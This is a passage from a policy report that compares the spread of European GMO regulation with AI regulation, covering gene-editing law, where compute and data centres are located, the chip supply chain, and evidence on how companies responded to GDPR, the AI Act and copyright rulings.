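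Some of Africa's restrictions have also loosened. Nigeria approved an insect-resistant GM cowpea in 2019, and Ghana later did the same. Kenya imposed a ban in 2012 after a French study linked GM maize to tumours in rats. The journal later retracted the study, and Kenya lifted the ban in 2022, although opponents have fought that decision in court. All three countries belong to the Cartagena Protocol and have their own biosafety laws, so requiring permission for each GM crop does not necessarily keep such crops out.

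European law had even less influence on the treatment of gene editing. Chile, Brazil, Japan, India and the Philippines followed Argentina in exempting many edited plants without foreign DNA from GMO rules. Nigeria published guidelines for doing so in 2020 and Kenya in 2022, while the EU still applied its full GMO law to gene editing, so neither country was simply following Europe. South Africa decided in 2021 to keep edited plants under its GMO law, although it had grown GM crops for longer than any other African country.

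### Europe relaxes its own rules

The EU has since moved in the same direction. In 2019, a year after the Court of Justice placed gene editing under GMO law, the member states asked the Commission to study the consequences. The Commission's 2021 study concluded that the law was not fit for plants made with certain new techniques, and the Commission proposed a replacement in July 2023. The member states did not adopt their formal position until April 2026. Parliament approved that position without amendments on 17 June 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Adoption of legislative acts following the European Parliament's second reading*, 2026). The Cypriot and Hungarian parliaments had objected that the proposal took over decisions that belonged to national governments.

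The law covers targeted mutagenesis, the kind of gene editing that the Court had ruled on, and cisgenesis, which gives a plant DNA from others that breeders could have crossed with it anyway. The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides the resulting plants into two categories and leaves transgenic plants under the old law:

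| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Transgenic plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Equivalent to conventional plants | Other plants made with the two techniques | Plants with DNA from species they can't cross with |
| Before sale | Official check that the plant qualifies | Authorisation, with a risk assessment adapted to the plant | Full GMO authorisation |
| Labels | Seed only | Seed and products | Seed and products |
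| National bans on cultivation | No opt-out under GMO law | Allowed | Allowed |
| Organic farming | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A plant falls into category 1 if its changes stay within set limits. With targeted mutagenesis, a breeder may delete any amount of DNA but may replace or insert no more than 20 nucleotides (the units of DNA) at a time. No more than three such changes may fall within the coding part of any one gene. With cisgenesis, a breeder may insert longer sequences from the breeders' gene pool if they either don't interrupt any of the plant's genes or produce a combination that already exists in that pool.

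The total may not exceed 20 changes for each basic set of chromosomes. The cultivated potato has four sets, so the Ghent company could make up to 80 changes. It could also insert a blight-resistance gene from a wild potato if the insertion met the other conditions. Foreign DNA used during editing doesn't count against the plant if the breeder removes it before release.

Plants made tolerant to herbicides and plants that produce a known insecticide can't enter category 1, however small the genetic change. These traits account for almost all GM crops grown worldwide, so the EU has relaxed its rules mainly for products that the older industry didn't sell.

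The change could matter most for field trials. A breeder will apply to a national authority for category 1 status before the first trial, and the decision will go to EU level only if the Commission or another country objects. Once granted, the status will cover further trials and sales throughout the EU, and any offspring produced by ordinary crossing. This single check will replace the separate consents and authorisation required under the old law.

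The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it applies only from 17 July 2028, and the old GMO rules cover edited plants until then, according to the European Commission. Officials need the two years to decide what information applicants must provide and how authorities should check it. The new procedure will open ten years after the Court's ruling.

The law will also apply to imported plants, according to *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques*, from Lithuania's Ministry of Environment. A gene-edited African banana that qualified for category 1 would no longer need the GMO approval that threatened the Flemish start-up MusaRadix.

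Foreign rules may have contributed to Europe's change in policy. According to the regulation's preamble, the old law is hard to enforce when laboratories can't identify edited plants. This is especially a problem for imports from countries that don't register such plants. The ability to enforce rules is one of Anu Bradford's conditions for a Brussels effect, and the EU lacked it for these plants. The preamble also cites the competitiveness of European farming. But European breeders and scientists had been asking for the same change since 2018, so we can't tell how much foreign rules contributed.

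Europe's procedures for regulating GM crops spread more widely than its reluctance to approve them. Most countries now belong to a treaty that lets them refuse GM seed when the science is uncertain, and many have labelling laws or biosafety committees. These institutions have lasted. The reluctance spread mostly to countries that sold to Europe, relied on its aid or saw little use for the crops, and several of those countries have since changed their minds.

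For researchers, the delays may have mattered more than the laws that remain. Monsanto's wheat disappeared from North American fields, and African farmers waited years for crops that scientists could have tested earlier. Where that happened, European caution helped suppress research in other countries, whereas merely driving the work abroad would have increased it there.

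## What ties frontier AI development to a place

After 1997 Europe lost most of its GMO field trials, but many of the laboratories behind them stayed. AI work could also be split between countries, because its parts depend on different things. A frontier AI company trains models by running a single calculation on many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It employs researchers to design the models and managers to run the business from a headquarters. It also runs the finished models in data centres and sends their answers to users over the internet.

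| Part of AI work | Counterpart for a GM crop | What ties it to a place |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Field trial | Chips, electricity and a building for them |
| Research staff | Laboratory scientists and breeders | Colleagues, pay, family and visas |
| Headquarters | Headquarters | Investors, tax and company law |
| Service to users | Sales of seed and harvests | Very little, apart from local law |

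Training runs are easier to relocate than field trials. A potato meant for European fields needs trials in Europe, but the location of the chips makes little difference to the resulting model, and researchers can start and monitor a run from another continent. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) mentions OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, about 2,100 kilometres from the company's headquarters in San Francisco. Anthropic, also in San Francisco, uses an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana.

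A location-based rule on training would therefore be easier to avoid than a field trial permit. Suppose France restricted large training runs, and a developer in Paris moved its one run a year to a rented data centre in Texas. The leakage rate would be 100 percent if we counted training runs but zero if we counted researchers, who would all still be in Paris.

Researchers are harder to move than data. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, the United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, including an 80 percent fall in the latest year. The inflow was therefore still at about 55 percent of its 2017 level a year earlier, so about half of the total fall is recent. Whatever caused it, far fewer people are now making the move to the United States that critics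 of European rules worry about.

A headquarters can move without much of the work, as when BASF transferred its plant science headquarters to North Carolina and kept laboratories in Ghent and Berlin. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) found similar gaps between where AI supply chain companies are based and where production takes place. It distinguishes 137 positions that a country can hold in the industry. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland are linked to nine of them, but production in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnamese companies are linked to one, while Vietnam hosts four, including plants that assemble and test chips. Neither a company's headquarters nor its local production is enough to give a government control.

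Distance matters least for serving users. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, although the United States and China control most of the infrastructure, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). The World Bank describes computing power as "highly tradable across borders". Seed has to cross a border physically, but a developer in Texas can serve a user in Lyon without sending anything through customs. France or the EU can still regulate anyone who serves people there.

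### Where the machines and the models are

The United States has most of the world's AI computing power. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates from customs and production records that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Drawing on the same research, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new computing power reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China had about 18 percent of the chips, but they were weaker on average, partly because of American export controls.

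*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives similar shares for large machines, 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. China's real share may be higher. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who also used Epoch AI's data, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound because China discloses so little.

The EU has less than 5 percent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues believe that Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres together have less computing power than New Carlisle alone. Counting buildings would be misleading because a data centre, like a field trial, can be almost any size. Germany has 529 data centres of all kinds, more than China's 449.

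The pattern for models is similar. Stanford HAI, using a list from Epoch AI, counted 95 notable models released in 2025. Of these, 50 came from the United States, 30 from China, five from South Korea and two from Europe. One of the European models was French and the other British, so the EU had one. A model counts for a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there, so a model trained in Texas by a team in Paris would count as French.

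American developers have already separated much of their computing from their research without leaving the country. California attracted $218 billion of the $285.9 billion in US private AI investment in 2025, according to The Next Web (2026). But there are AI data centres in Abilene, Texas, and New Carlisle, Indiana, and the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, is in Tennessee.

### What decides where a data centre goes

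If the trends reported in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* continue, the leading machine of 2030 will need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power. Launching a new GM trait worldwide costs a company about $115 million, so that hardware would cost as much as about 1,700 traits. Only very large companies can pay for sites on this scale. America's biggest technology companies were due to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026.

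Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries to find out what matters most to the owner. They estimate that the American version is worth roughly $10 billion over its life, and that various setbacks would reduce its value as follows:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
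| Opening six months late | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

At full capacity the site would earn about $2.4 billion a year. A one-year delay would cost much less than that, because most of the income would be postponed, not lost. Subsidies and wages have limited influence on location because most of the spending is on chips and other equipment that cost about the same everywhere.

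On these figures, a safety rule that cost the owner $50 million would matter much less than a six-month wait for a grid connection, and a safety review that delayed the opening by three months would cost more than three times as much as the rule. Delay also did more harm than fees in the calculations for GM crops. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates depend on public data and debatable assumptions. The estimates are also for a 100-megawatt site, which is no longer big enough to train a frontier model.

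They estimate that getting from approval to running chips takes an average of about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and 24 in the United States, where the fast projects are mostly in states like Texas and not in California. Most other countries take two to three years, and Germany is the slowest of the ten. The rankings could easily change, since a one-year delay would drop the United States from near the top to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Some projects are far quicker than average. xAI and Nvidia built the first Colossus in 122 days, according to the Tony Blair Institute (2024), though they put it in a disused factory.

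Costs alone would give companies little reason to prefer the Gulf. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* finds that a 100-megawatt site costs about the same to build and run there as in the United States. That comparison leaves out the time needed to connect a large site to the grid, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider the decisive factor.

Electricity limits many countries more than money does. CSIS's *Great Power Competition* cites an International Energy Agency estimate that Japan's data centres could use 16 terawatt-hours more a year by 2030, an increase of 80 percent. The increase equals a continuous supply of about 1.8 gigawatts, a fifth of what the leading machine of 2030 would draw.

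Europe has plenty of wind, sun and hydropower, but the World Economic Forum (2026) argues that it fails to supply this power when and where people need it. Electricity use in Germany and Britain has fallen by 15–30 percent since 2005, so the system's fixed costs are spread over fewer units and each unit costs more. Governments have also added obstacles. In *Compute für alle*, Grimm criticises Germany for adding requirements to an EU energy-efficiency law that originally required data centres only to report.

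Public support for European sites has been slow too. In June 2025, when Abilene received its first chips, the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its plan for AI "gigafactories". By December, Abilene had about 100,000 chips, and the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals. By June 2026, construction of the gigafactories had not begun. None of these obstacles comes from AI safety law, so much of Europe's lack of data centres has causes other than the AI Act.

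### The chip supply chain

An AI developer can choose among many sites but very few chip suppliers. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI, but Nvidia only designs them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. Its leading suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the processor and the memory in one package. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* treats TSMC's most advanced silicon wafers, its packaging and the memory as the three critical parts of the supply chain. Earlier in that chain, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

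With so few suppliers, outsiders can track the chips. Epoch AI could estimate national shares from customs records because, as 何 explains, almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. The data centres are also hard to hide. The Abilene site had more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2025, and anyone with satellite images can see a site of that size expand.

Nobody could track crop research this way, because laboratory work needs no notification, most trial plots are small, and seeds multiply. Bayer's experimental rice turned up in the American harvest years after its field trials.

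*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with genetic engineering, nuclear technology, encryption and the internet, and concludes that physical assets are far easier to govern than knowledge or software. Vermeer suggests controls like those on nuclear technology if dangerous AI needs large resources, and an approach closer to that used for genetic engineering if it becomes widely accessible. Frontier training currently fits the first case because of the chips it needs. The finished model, however, is only a file, which its owner or a thief can copy.

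The United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022, and the restrictions have clearly held China back. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

But Epoch AI estimates that smugglers evaded the controls and brought China computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total and about 4 percent of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI reports for the world. Export controls can therefore keep most of the world's chips out of a country and still let in enough for a large research programme.

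Smuggling on this scale can show up in trade data, but only after the servers have arrived. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China total more than 1.5 gigawatts, over seven times Abilene's capacity at the end of 2025.

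In December 2026 American policy was still unsettled. Nanos and colleagues describe new restrictions and further bills in Congress, and Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* sets out a choice between strict enforcement and a more transactional approach to China. Few other governments could copy whatever policy the United States chooses, because it has power over the main chip designers and much of their supply chain, while most countries can control only the data centres on their own territory.

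### How quickly the work could move

A company can't move an existing data centre abroad, and building a new one usually takes about two years. Demand for chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so a developer that wanted to leave a country would have to compete for capacity elsewhere.

Renting chips makes it easier for developers to move training to another country. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and most of these companies rent chips to others. A separate Epoch AI analysis points out that much of the world's capacity is not used by leading developers. A rich developer could outbid other customers and start its next training run in another country within months. But it would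 still need tens of thousands of fast chips wired together at one site or a few, and not many countries have such a site.

Rapid growth also makes existing data centres less effective at tying the industry to a place, because a country could lose most of its share of computing power even if none of them closed. Sales of new AI computing power double about every nine months. If the total installed doubles at that rate too, it quadruples in a year and a half. A country that started with 75 percent of the total, kept every machine and added none would then have about 19 percent. Projects already under construction would delay the fall.

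Several countries are trying to attract the new sites, including the UAE, which has gigawatt-scale projects. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's future, predicts that Europe's AI capacity will grow from 2.3 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to over 17 by 2031, assuming developers complete most of their announced projects. France would have the largest share. Even 17 gigawatts would be less than twice the power of the single leading machine projected for 2030.

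Security concerns may keep some training at home. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly target data centres, and war in the Middle East has made the Gulf a riskier choice. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an 18-month delay caused by the war would drop the UAE to fourth in their ranking.

Downloadable models avoid most of these limits. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run or modify the model. In Stanford HAI's count for 2025, unrestricted release of this kind was the second most common way to make a notable model available, after access through the developer's own servers. A researcher in a strict country can download a model trained elsewhere, and a researcher in a lenient country can adapt a model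 from a strict one. Adapting a model takes far less computing power than training it, so control over large sites matters less for this work.

A large lead in computing power does not guarantee an equally large lead in results. In March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of its closest Chinese competitor, according to Stanford HAI (2026), even though the United States had several times as much computing power. This is one measure at one time, but it suggests that research pushed out of the leading country could remain useful without equally large facilities.

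### Europe was already behind

Before it regulated, Europe was in a very different position in GM crops than in AI. In 1997, allowing for the longer European notifications, Europe did roughly nine tenths as much field testing of GM crops as the United States. It was also home to several of the largest companies in the field, so the collapse of its trials was a real decline that needs explaining.

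Europe had no comparable base in AI to lose when the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, entered into force in August 2024. The Act's obligations for developers of general-purpose models began a year later. *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni 2025) cites figures from before the law applied, taken from Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the EU economy. Since 2017, 73 percent of foundation models, the large general models on which developers build other products, had come from the United States and 15 percent from China, leaving at most 12 percent for Europe and everyone else. In 2023 the EU attracted $8 billion of venture capital for AI, compared with $68 billion in the United States.

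Europe's lack of frontier models today therefore does not by itself show that the AI Act drove developers away. Csernatoni mainly blames a fragmented market, a shortage of investors willing to take risks and dependence on American cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have nearly 70 percent of the European cloud market, while the largest European provider has 2 percent.

Regulation could still have contributed to Europe's low share. Draghi's report attributed much of Europe's weak competitiveness to inconsistent and restrictive rules, and Csernatoni accepts that a reputation for strictness can deter founders and investors before they start. The EU's data protection law had applied since 2018, and the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, so investors could have reacted before the Act took effect. But the American lead in computing power and capital has other sources too, and the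 low share doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

It also makes any later departure of research hard to detect. If Europe went from two notable models a year to one, the change could be due to chance. The closest match for the Europe of 1997 is the United States, particularly California, where a strict rule would affect developers who already lead the field and have a lot to move.

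## How AI developers have responded to regulation so far

Laws on frontier AI are much newer than European GMO law, which has been in force for more than thirty years. The AI Act's obligations for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026. Most research on how technology companies react to European rules therefore concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since May 2018.

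### Patents and inventors

Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, used a database of 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to look for damage from three sets of EU rules. These were the GDPR, the Green Deal (a climate programme announced in 2019) and the AI Act. For each one they picked out patents in a related technology and compared yearly applications before and after. Applications grew as follows:

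| Rules and technology | EU | US | Rest of world | EU, international only | US, international only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: privacy technology | 22.6% | 47.4% | 40.4% | 70.9% | 44.2% |
| Green Deal: green technology | 20.2% | 3.2% | 24.7% | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| AI Act: core AI methods | 97.9% | 78.6% | 102.3% | 126.7% | 104.9% |

The last two columns include only patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three, which Tomić and Dragičević treat as a sign of quality. European applications did not fall in any of the three fields. They grew faster than American ones in green technology and AI, and also in privacy technology when only the international patents are counted. Tomić and Dragičević conclude that the rules did not suppress innovation, and that they encouraged it where the EU combined them with subsidies and other industrial policy.

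The absence of a decline is weak evidence in a fast-growing field, since a law could have halved the growth of European AI patenting without causing one. Research spending as a share of the economy also rose after each set of rules, but it rose faster in the United States. After the GDPR, for instance, it grew by 10.5 percent in the EU and 22.8 percent in the United States. However, the gap had been widening since 2005, and Tomić and Dragičević found that it did not start widening faster when any of the rules arrived, which is evidence against the rules having caused it.

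The timing of the AI comparison is a more basic problem. Tomić and Dragičević date the AI Act from April 2021, when the Commission proposed it, and compare patenting in 2016–20 with patenting in 2021 alone. But the Act became law three years later, and companies that applied for patents in 2021 had done much of the work before they saw the proposal. The comparison shows that European AI patenting was growing quickly when the Commission published its draft, but it provides very little evidence of how developers reacted to the law.

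The GDPR analysis counted patents on computer security and cryptography. Companies need these technologies to comply with the GDPR, so the law should have increased demand for them. It mainly raised costs for other products, such as apps that depend on personal data. Using security patents to judge the law's harm is a bit like using patents on tests for GM seed to judge what GMO law did to plant breeding.

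The quality filter may also favour Europe. A team of inventors in Munich, Lyon and Delft spans three countries, while a team in Boston, Austin and Seattle spans only one. EU research grants usually require partners from at least three countries, so more collaboration within Europe would look like better inventions.

European companies are also more likely than American ones to apply for patents in Europe. The European Patent Office gets 43 percent of its applications from its own member states, according to Agence Europe's *United States remains leading country of origin for European patent applications*. This home advantage would distort growth rates only if it changed. A strict law could change it by leading American companies to stop patenting products they no longer expected to sell in Europe, as may have happened with CRISPR-edited plants. American applications would then grow more slowly,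 and Europe would seem to be pulling ahead because the law had deterred American companies.

Other patent data look worse for Europe. SUERF's *Reviving Europe’s Innovation Edge* reports that, in applications under the international patent treaty, China has overtaken Europe and the United States in AI since 2008. CASSIS's *Policy Brief about Europe's Digital Patent Decline* (2026), from a research centre at the University of Bonn, reports that Europe's share of digital patents is shrinking. These findings don't contradict the table, because Europe's share can fall while its total grows, but they make it harder to describe Europe as a winner.

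Tomić and Dragičević also used a method called synthetic control. They compared the EU after each set of rules with a weighted mix of other countries that had followed a similar path beforehand. The EU was 4.6 percentage points below this mix in privacy technology and 3.8 points above it in AI. They could not find a good match for green technology.

To see whether chance could explain the gaps, Tomić and Dragičević repeated the exercise for 11 other countries as if each had adopted the rules. The privacy gap ranked third out of 12, and the probability of ranking that high by chance is 25 percent. Even for first place, the probability would have been about 8 percent, and researchers usually require 5 percent or less. The test therefore could not have produced a statistically significant result, however much harm the GDPR had done. Tomić and Dragičević accept that the test is not sufficient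 evidence on its own.

They estimate that regulation accounts for only 1.7 percent of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States, with a margin of error from −4.0 to 9.7 percent. They used data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 and compared six factors. Fragmented capital markets accounted for 51 percent of the gap, the mix of industries for 48 percent and public research spending for 34 percent. The shares overlap, so all six add up to about 155 percent.

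The 2 percent figure comes from a study that measured regulation with an OECD index of rules that restrict competition, such as barriers to starting a business. A country could adopt the AI Act without its score changing much. The study also treated venture capital as a separate factor, so if a privacy law scared investors away, the damage would appear under venture capital and not under regulation. The figure is a reasonable estimate for one kind of business regulation, but applying it to the GDPR or the AI Act would be a mistake.

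Tomić and Dragičević tested whether Europe was losing its AI researchers by comparing where the inventors on AI patents lived with where the applicants were based. In 2022, EU applicants filed the equivalent of 98 patents invented by US residents, while US applicants filed about 77 invented by EU residents. Tomić and Dragičević call this a net flow of AI talent from the United States to the EU.

None of these inventors necessarily moved. If a German carmaker opened an AI laboratory in California and patented what its staff invented, those patents would count towards the supposed flow to Europe, even if the company had chosen California to escape European rules. In the same table, US residents' share of the inventive work on European applicants' AI patents fell from 11.8 percent in 2018 to 8.1 percent in 2022. If European companies had been shifting their AI research to America, we would expect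 that share to have risen. This is modest evidence against relocation, although the data end before the AI Act became law.

Patents are a poor guide to frontier AI. A company can patent a neural network that inspects car parts as easily as a method for training a frontier model, and frontier developers can keep their best methods secret. European AI patenting nearly doubled in Tomić and Dragičević's comparison, but the EU produced only one of the 95 notable models of 2025.

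### What the data protection law cost

The GDPR works largely as a market-access rule. It covers companies in the EU and foreign companies that offer goods or services to people there. A start-up that moved from Berlin to Boston would still have to follow it for its European users. As with GM seed, we should therefore expect the law to stop projects more often than it moves them elsewhere.

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affected venture capital, the money investors put into young companies, by comparing deals in Europe and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. INFORMS (2021), which published the study, reports that the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1 percent relative to the United States. The fall was about 31 percent for companies that relied heavily on data and 34 percent for early-stage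 deals. It was largest in the first six months after the regulation took effect.

*GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports that venture capital investment in European technology companies has fallen 26 percent relative to the United States since GDPR. ITIF cites a later policy paper, but the figure matches the narrower finding of the 2021 study, which counted deals rather than money invested and covered less than a year after the law took effect.

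Jin, Wagman and others later studied which investors had withdrawn. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) summarises an early version of that work, which covered 97,717 deals up to 2019. American-led deals in the EU fell by 21 percent relative to deals in the United States, and the money invested fell by 13 percent, or about $1.6 billion a year. Deals by European investors did not fall significantly, and the American withdrawal lessened over time. American investors also became more likely to partner on deals with European investors, who knew the local rules.

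The current version, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), has a stronger design. It measures how deals in data-heavy industries changed compared with other industries, then compares that difference between Europe and the United States. This removes the effect of anything that affected all European start-ups equally, such as a weak economy. Funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2 percent.

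All these estimates are relative to the United States, which can exaggerate the harm. Suppose Europe and the United States each have 100 deals a month, and the law leads investors to move ten from Europe to the United States. Europe then has 90 and the United States 110. European deals have fallen by 18 percent relative to American ones, but their actual number has fallen by only 10 percent. The 2021 study found similar results when it compared Europe with the rest of the world, so such exaggeration probably doesn't explain most of the effect.

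Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that investment flows towards regulated markets. Evidence from the first years of the GDPR suggests that investment in young companies instead moved away from the regulated market.

The GDPR had a larger effect on apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the loss of about a third of the available apps to the law, and found that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Some of the apps that disappeared may have had hardly any users. The drop in new apps matters more, because nobody can know in advance which of them would have succeeded. They estimate that in the long run the law reduced the benefit consumers got from apps by about a third.

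The costs seem much smaller for established companies. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used a large cloud provider's records from 2015 to 2021. Two years after the law took effect, EU companies stored 26 percent less data than comparable American ones and did 15 percent less computing. They estimate that the law made data 22 percent more expensive to use. But companies spend far more on computation than on storing data, and more still on staff and equipment, so total production costs rose by only about 0.1 percent in manufacturing and 0.6 percent in software. This still came to €18.1 billion a year across the industries studied.

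The estimated increase of 0.6 percent, which seems too small to deter a fifth of American-led deals, covers only the running costs of production. A start-up also has to pay for legal advice and new procedures before it has many customers. Demirer and colleagues cite survey evidence that compliance cost small and medium-sized businesses about $1.7 million. A large company can spread such a sum over its sales, as with approval costs for GM crops. Investors also didn't know how strictly national authorities would enforce the law, which may be why the effect faded.

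The GDPR studies mostly found that the law suppressed activity, though some investment may have gone to America instead. They provide little evidence about whether companies moved. Demirer and colleagues left out multinationals, which could most easily have shifted their computing abroad. Frontier developers also differ from the start-ups that the GDPR hurt most, because they raise billions and can afford large legal departments. The studies are therefore better evidence of how a costly rule would affect small AI companies than of how it would affect the few that train frontier models.

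### Threats, withheld products and moves

In May 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply, according to a Reuters report cited by Abiri. Two days later Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, and it opened an office in Dublin within the year. Carrying out the threat would have affected Europeans' access to ChatGPT but would not have moved a laboratory, because OpenAI did its research in San Francisco.

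Business Post's *Rival nations move to woo Europe’s AI start-ups* reports that within days of the AI Act's passage, Canada, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Britain and Denmark were offering start-ups subsidies, low taxes or lighter regulation. Denmark is in the EU, so a start-up that moved there would still be subject to the AI Act. The article doesn't name any company that accepted an offer.

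Large companies have more often kept products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta said it would not offer its future multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text, in the EU. Apple held back its first AI features that year, then released them to European iPhone users the following spring. Both companies mainly redirected sales, as Monsanto did when it withdrew its applications to grow GM crops in Europe. They continued the research and sold the results elsewhere.

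Meta's decision also affected outsiders, who can download its models and build on them. The licence for its Llama 3.2 multimodal models excluded people and companies based in the EU, so a start-up in Paris lost a research tool that its competitors in London could use. The exclusion may have suppressed some European research by preventing work that depended on the models from starting.

Apple withheld another product in June 2026, when it announced that its new voice assistant, Siri AI, would not come to European iPhones and iPads with that year's software (Apple, *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, 2026). The company blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that makes the largest platforms open up to rivals. There was no timeline for a European release, according to Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*.

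Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won't Engage* (2026) reports that Apple says it offered a special version for Europe and the Commission accepted none of its suggestions. Apple had a reason to give this account, since it was in a dispute with the Commission and could gain if its customers blamed the regulator.

But the DMA is a credible cause, because Apple treated its own products differently. 9to5Mac's *The new Siri won’t be available on iPhones in the EU* (2026) reports that Siri AI would still launch in the EU on Macs and Apple's headset, which are not subject to the same requirements. The GDPR and the AI Act apply to Macs as much as to iPhones, so they can't explain the difference. The cause was either the DMA's requirements or Apple's dispute with the Commission over them.

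Apple also told developers in the EU that they could not test or use the new features for iPhone and iPad apps, according to the announcement quoted in *No Siri AI in EU* (2026). A developer in Lyon who wanted to build such an app for American customers would have had to wait or do the work outside the EU. A rule about the European market gave developers a reason to move their work, but only because of how Apple chose to respond.

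Some AI companies have meanwhile expanded in Europe. Anthropic opened an office in Milan in May 2026, its sixth on the continent, as Reuters' *Anthropic to boost hiring in Europe after opening Milan office* (2026) reports. The others are in Dublin, Munich and Paris, and in London and Zurich, which are outside the EU. The company planned to triple its international workforce because of rising demand for its models. This expansion shows that the AI Act did not make Europe too unattractive to invest in, but the Act may still have affected research, since a developer can open offices to serve European customers and do most of its research at home.

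California is a better place to look for departures, because several leading frontier developers were already based there when it passed SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. OpenAI and Anthropic still had their headquarters in San Francisco in 2026. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres, moved its headquarters to Texas, but Elon Musk announced that move in July 2024, more than a year before SB 53 passed, citing a California law on gender identity in schools.

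OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in California, but this is weak evidence of how AI developers would respond to stricter laws. Both companies were already publishing safety policies, and Anthropic had supported the bill. They would also have gained little by moving, because the law also applies to companies with headquarters elsewhere.

### Training outside the reach of copyright law

Some rules give developers more reason to train their models abroad than to move their headquarters. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, a London company, for using its photographs without permission to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. British copyright law covers copying in Britain. Getty dropped its claim about training at the end of the trial in June 2025 because there was not enough evidence that anyone had trained the model there, according to Travers Smith's *A limited win for the AI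 industry*.

Getty then relied on a British law that restricts importing an "infringing copy" of a work, which includes some copies made abroad. Getty argued that the model's weights were an infringing copy because making them in Britain would have broken the law (Adde 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). The High Court rejected this argument on 4 November 2025. The judge held that the weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store copies of the photographs. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists an appeal as pending.

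Getty had in effect tried to turn a location-based rule into a market-access rule. Suppose a London developer would have to pay £30 million to license photographs to train a model in Manchester. Under the High Court's ruling, it could train the same model in a country that required no licence and still offer it to British customers. If chips cost the same to rent in both places, it would save the £30 million, and its researchers could stay in London. If every developer did this, the photographers would get nothing from the British rule.

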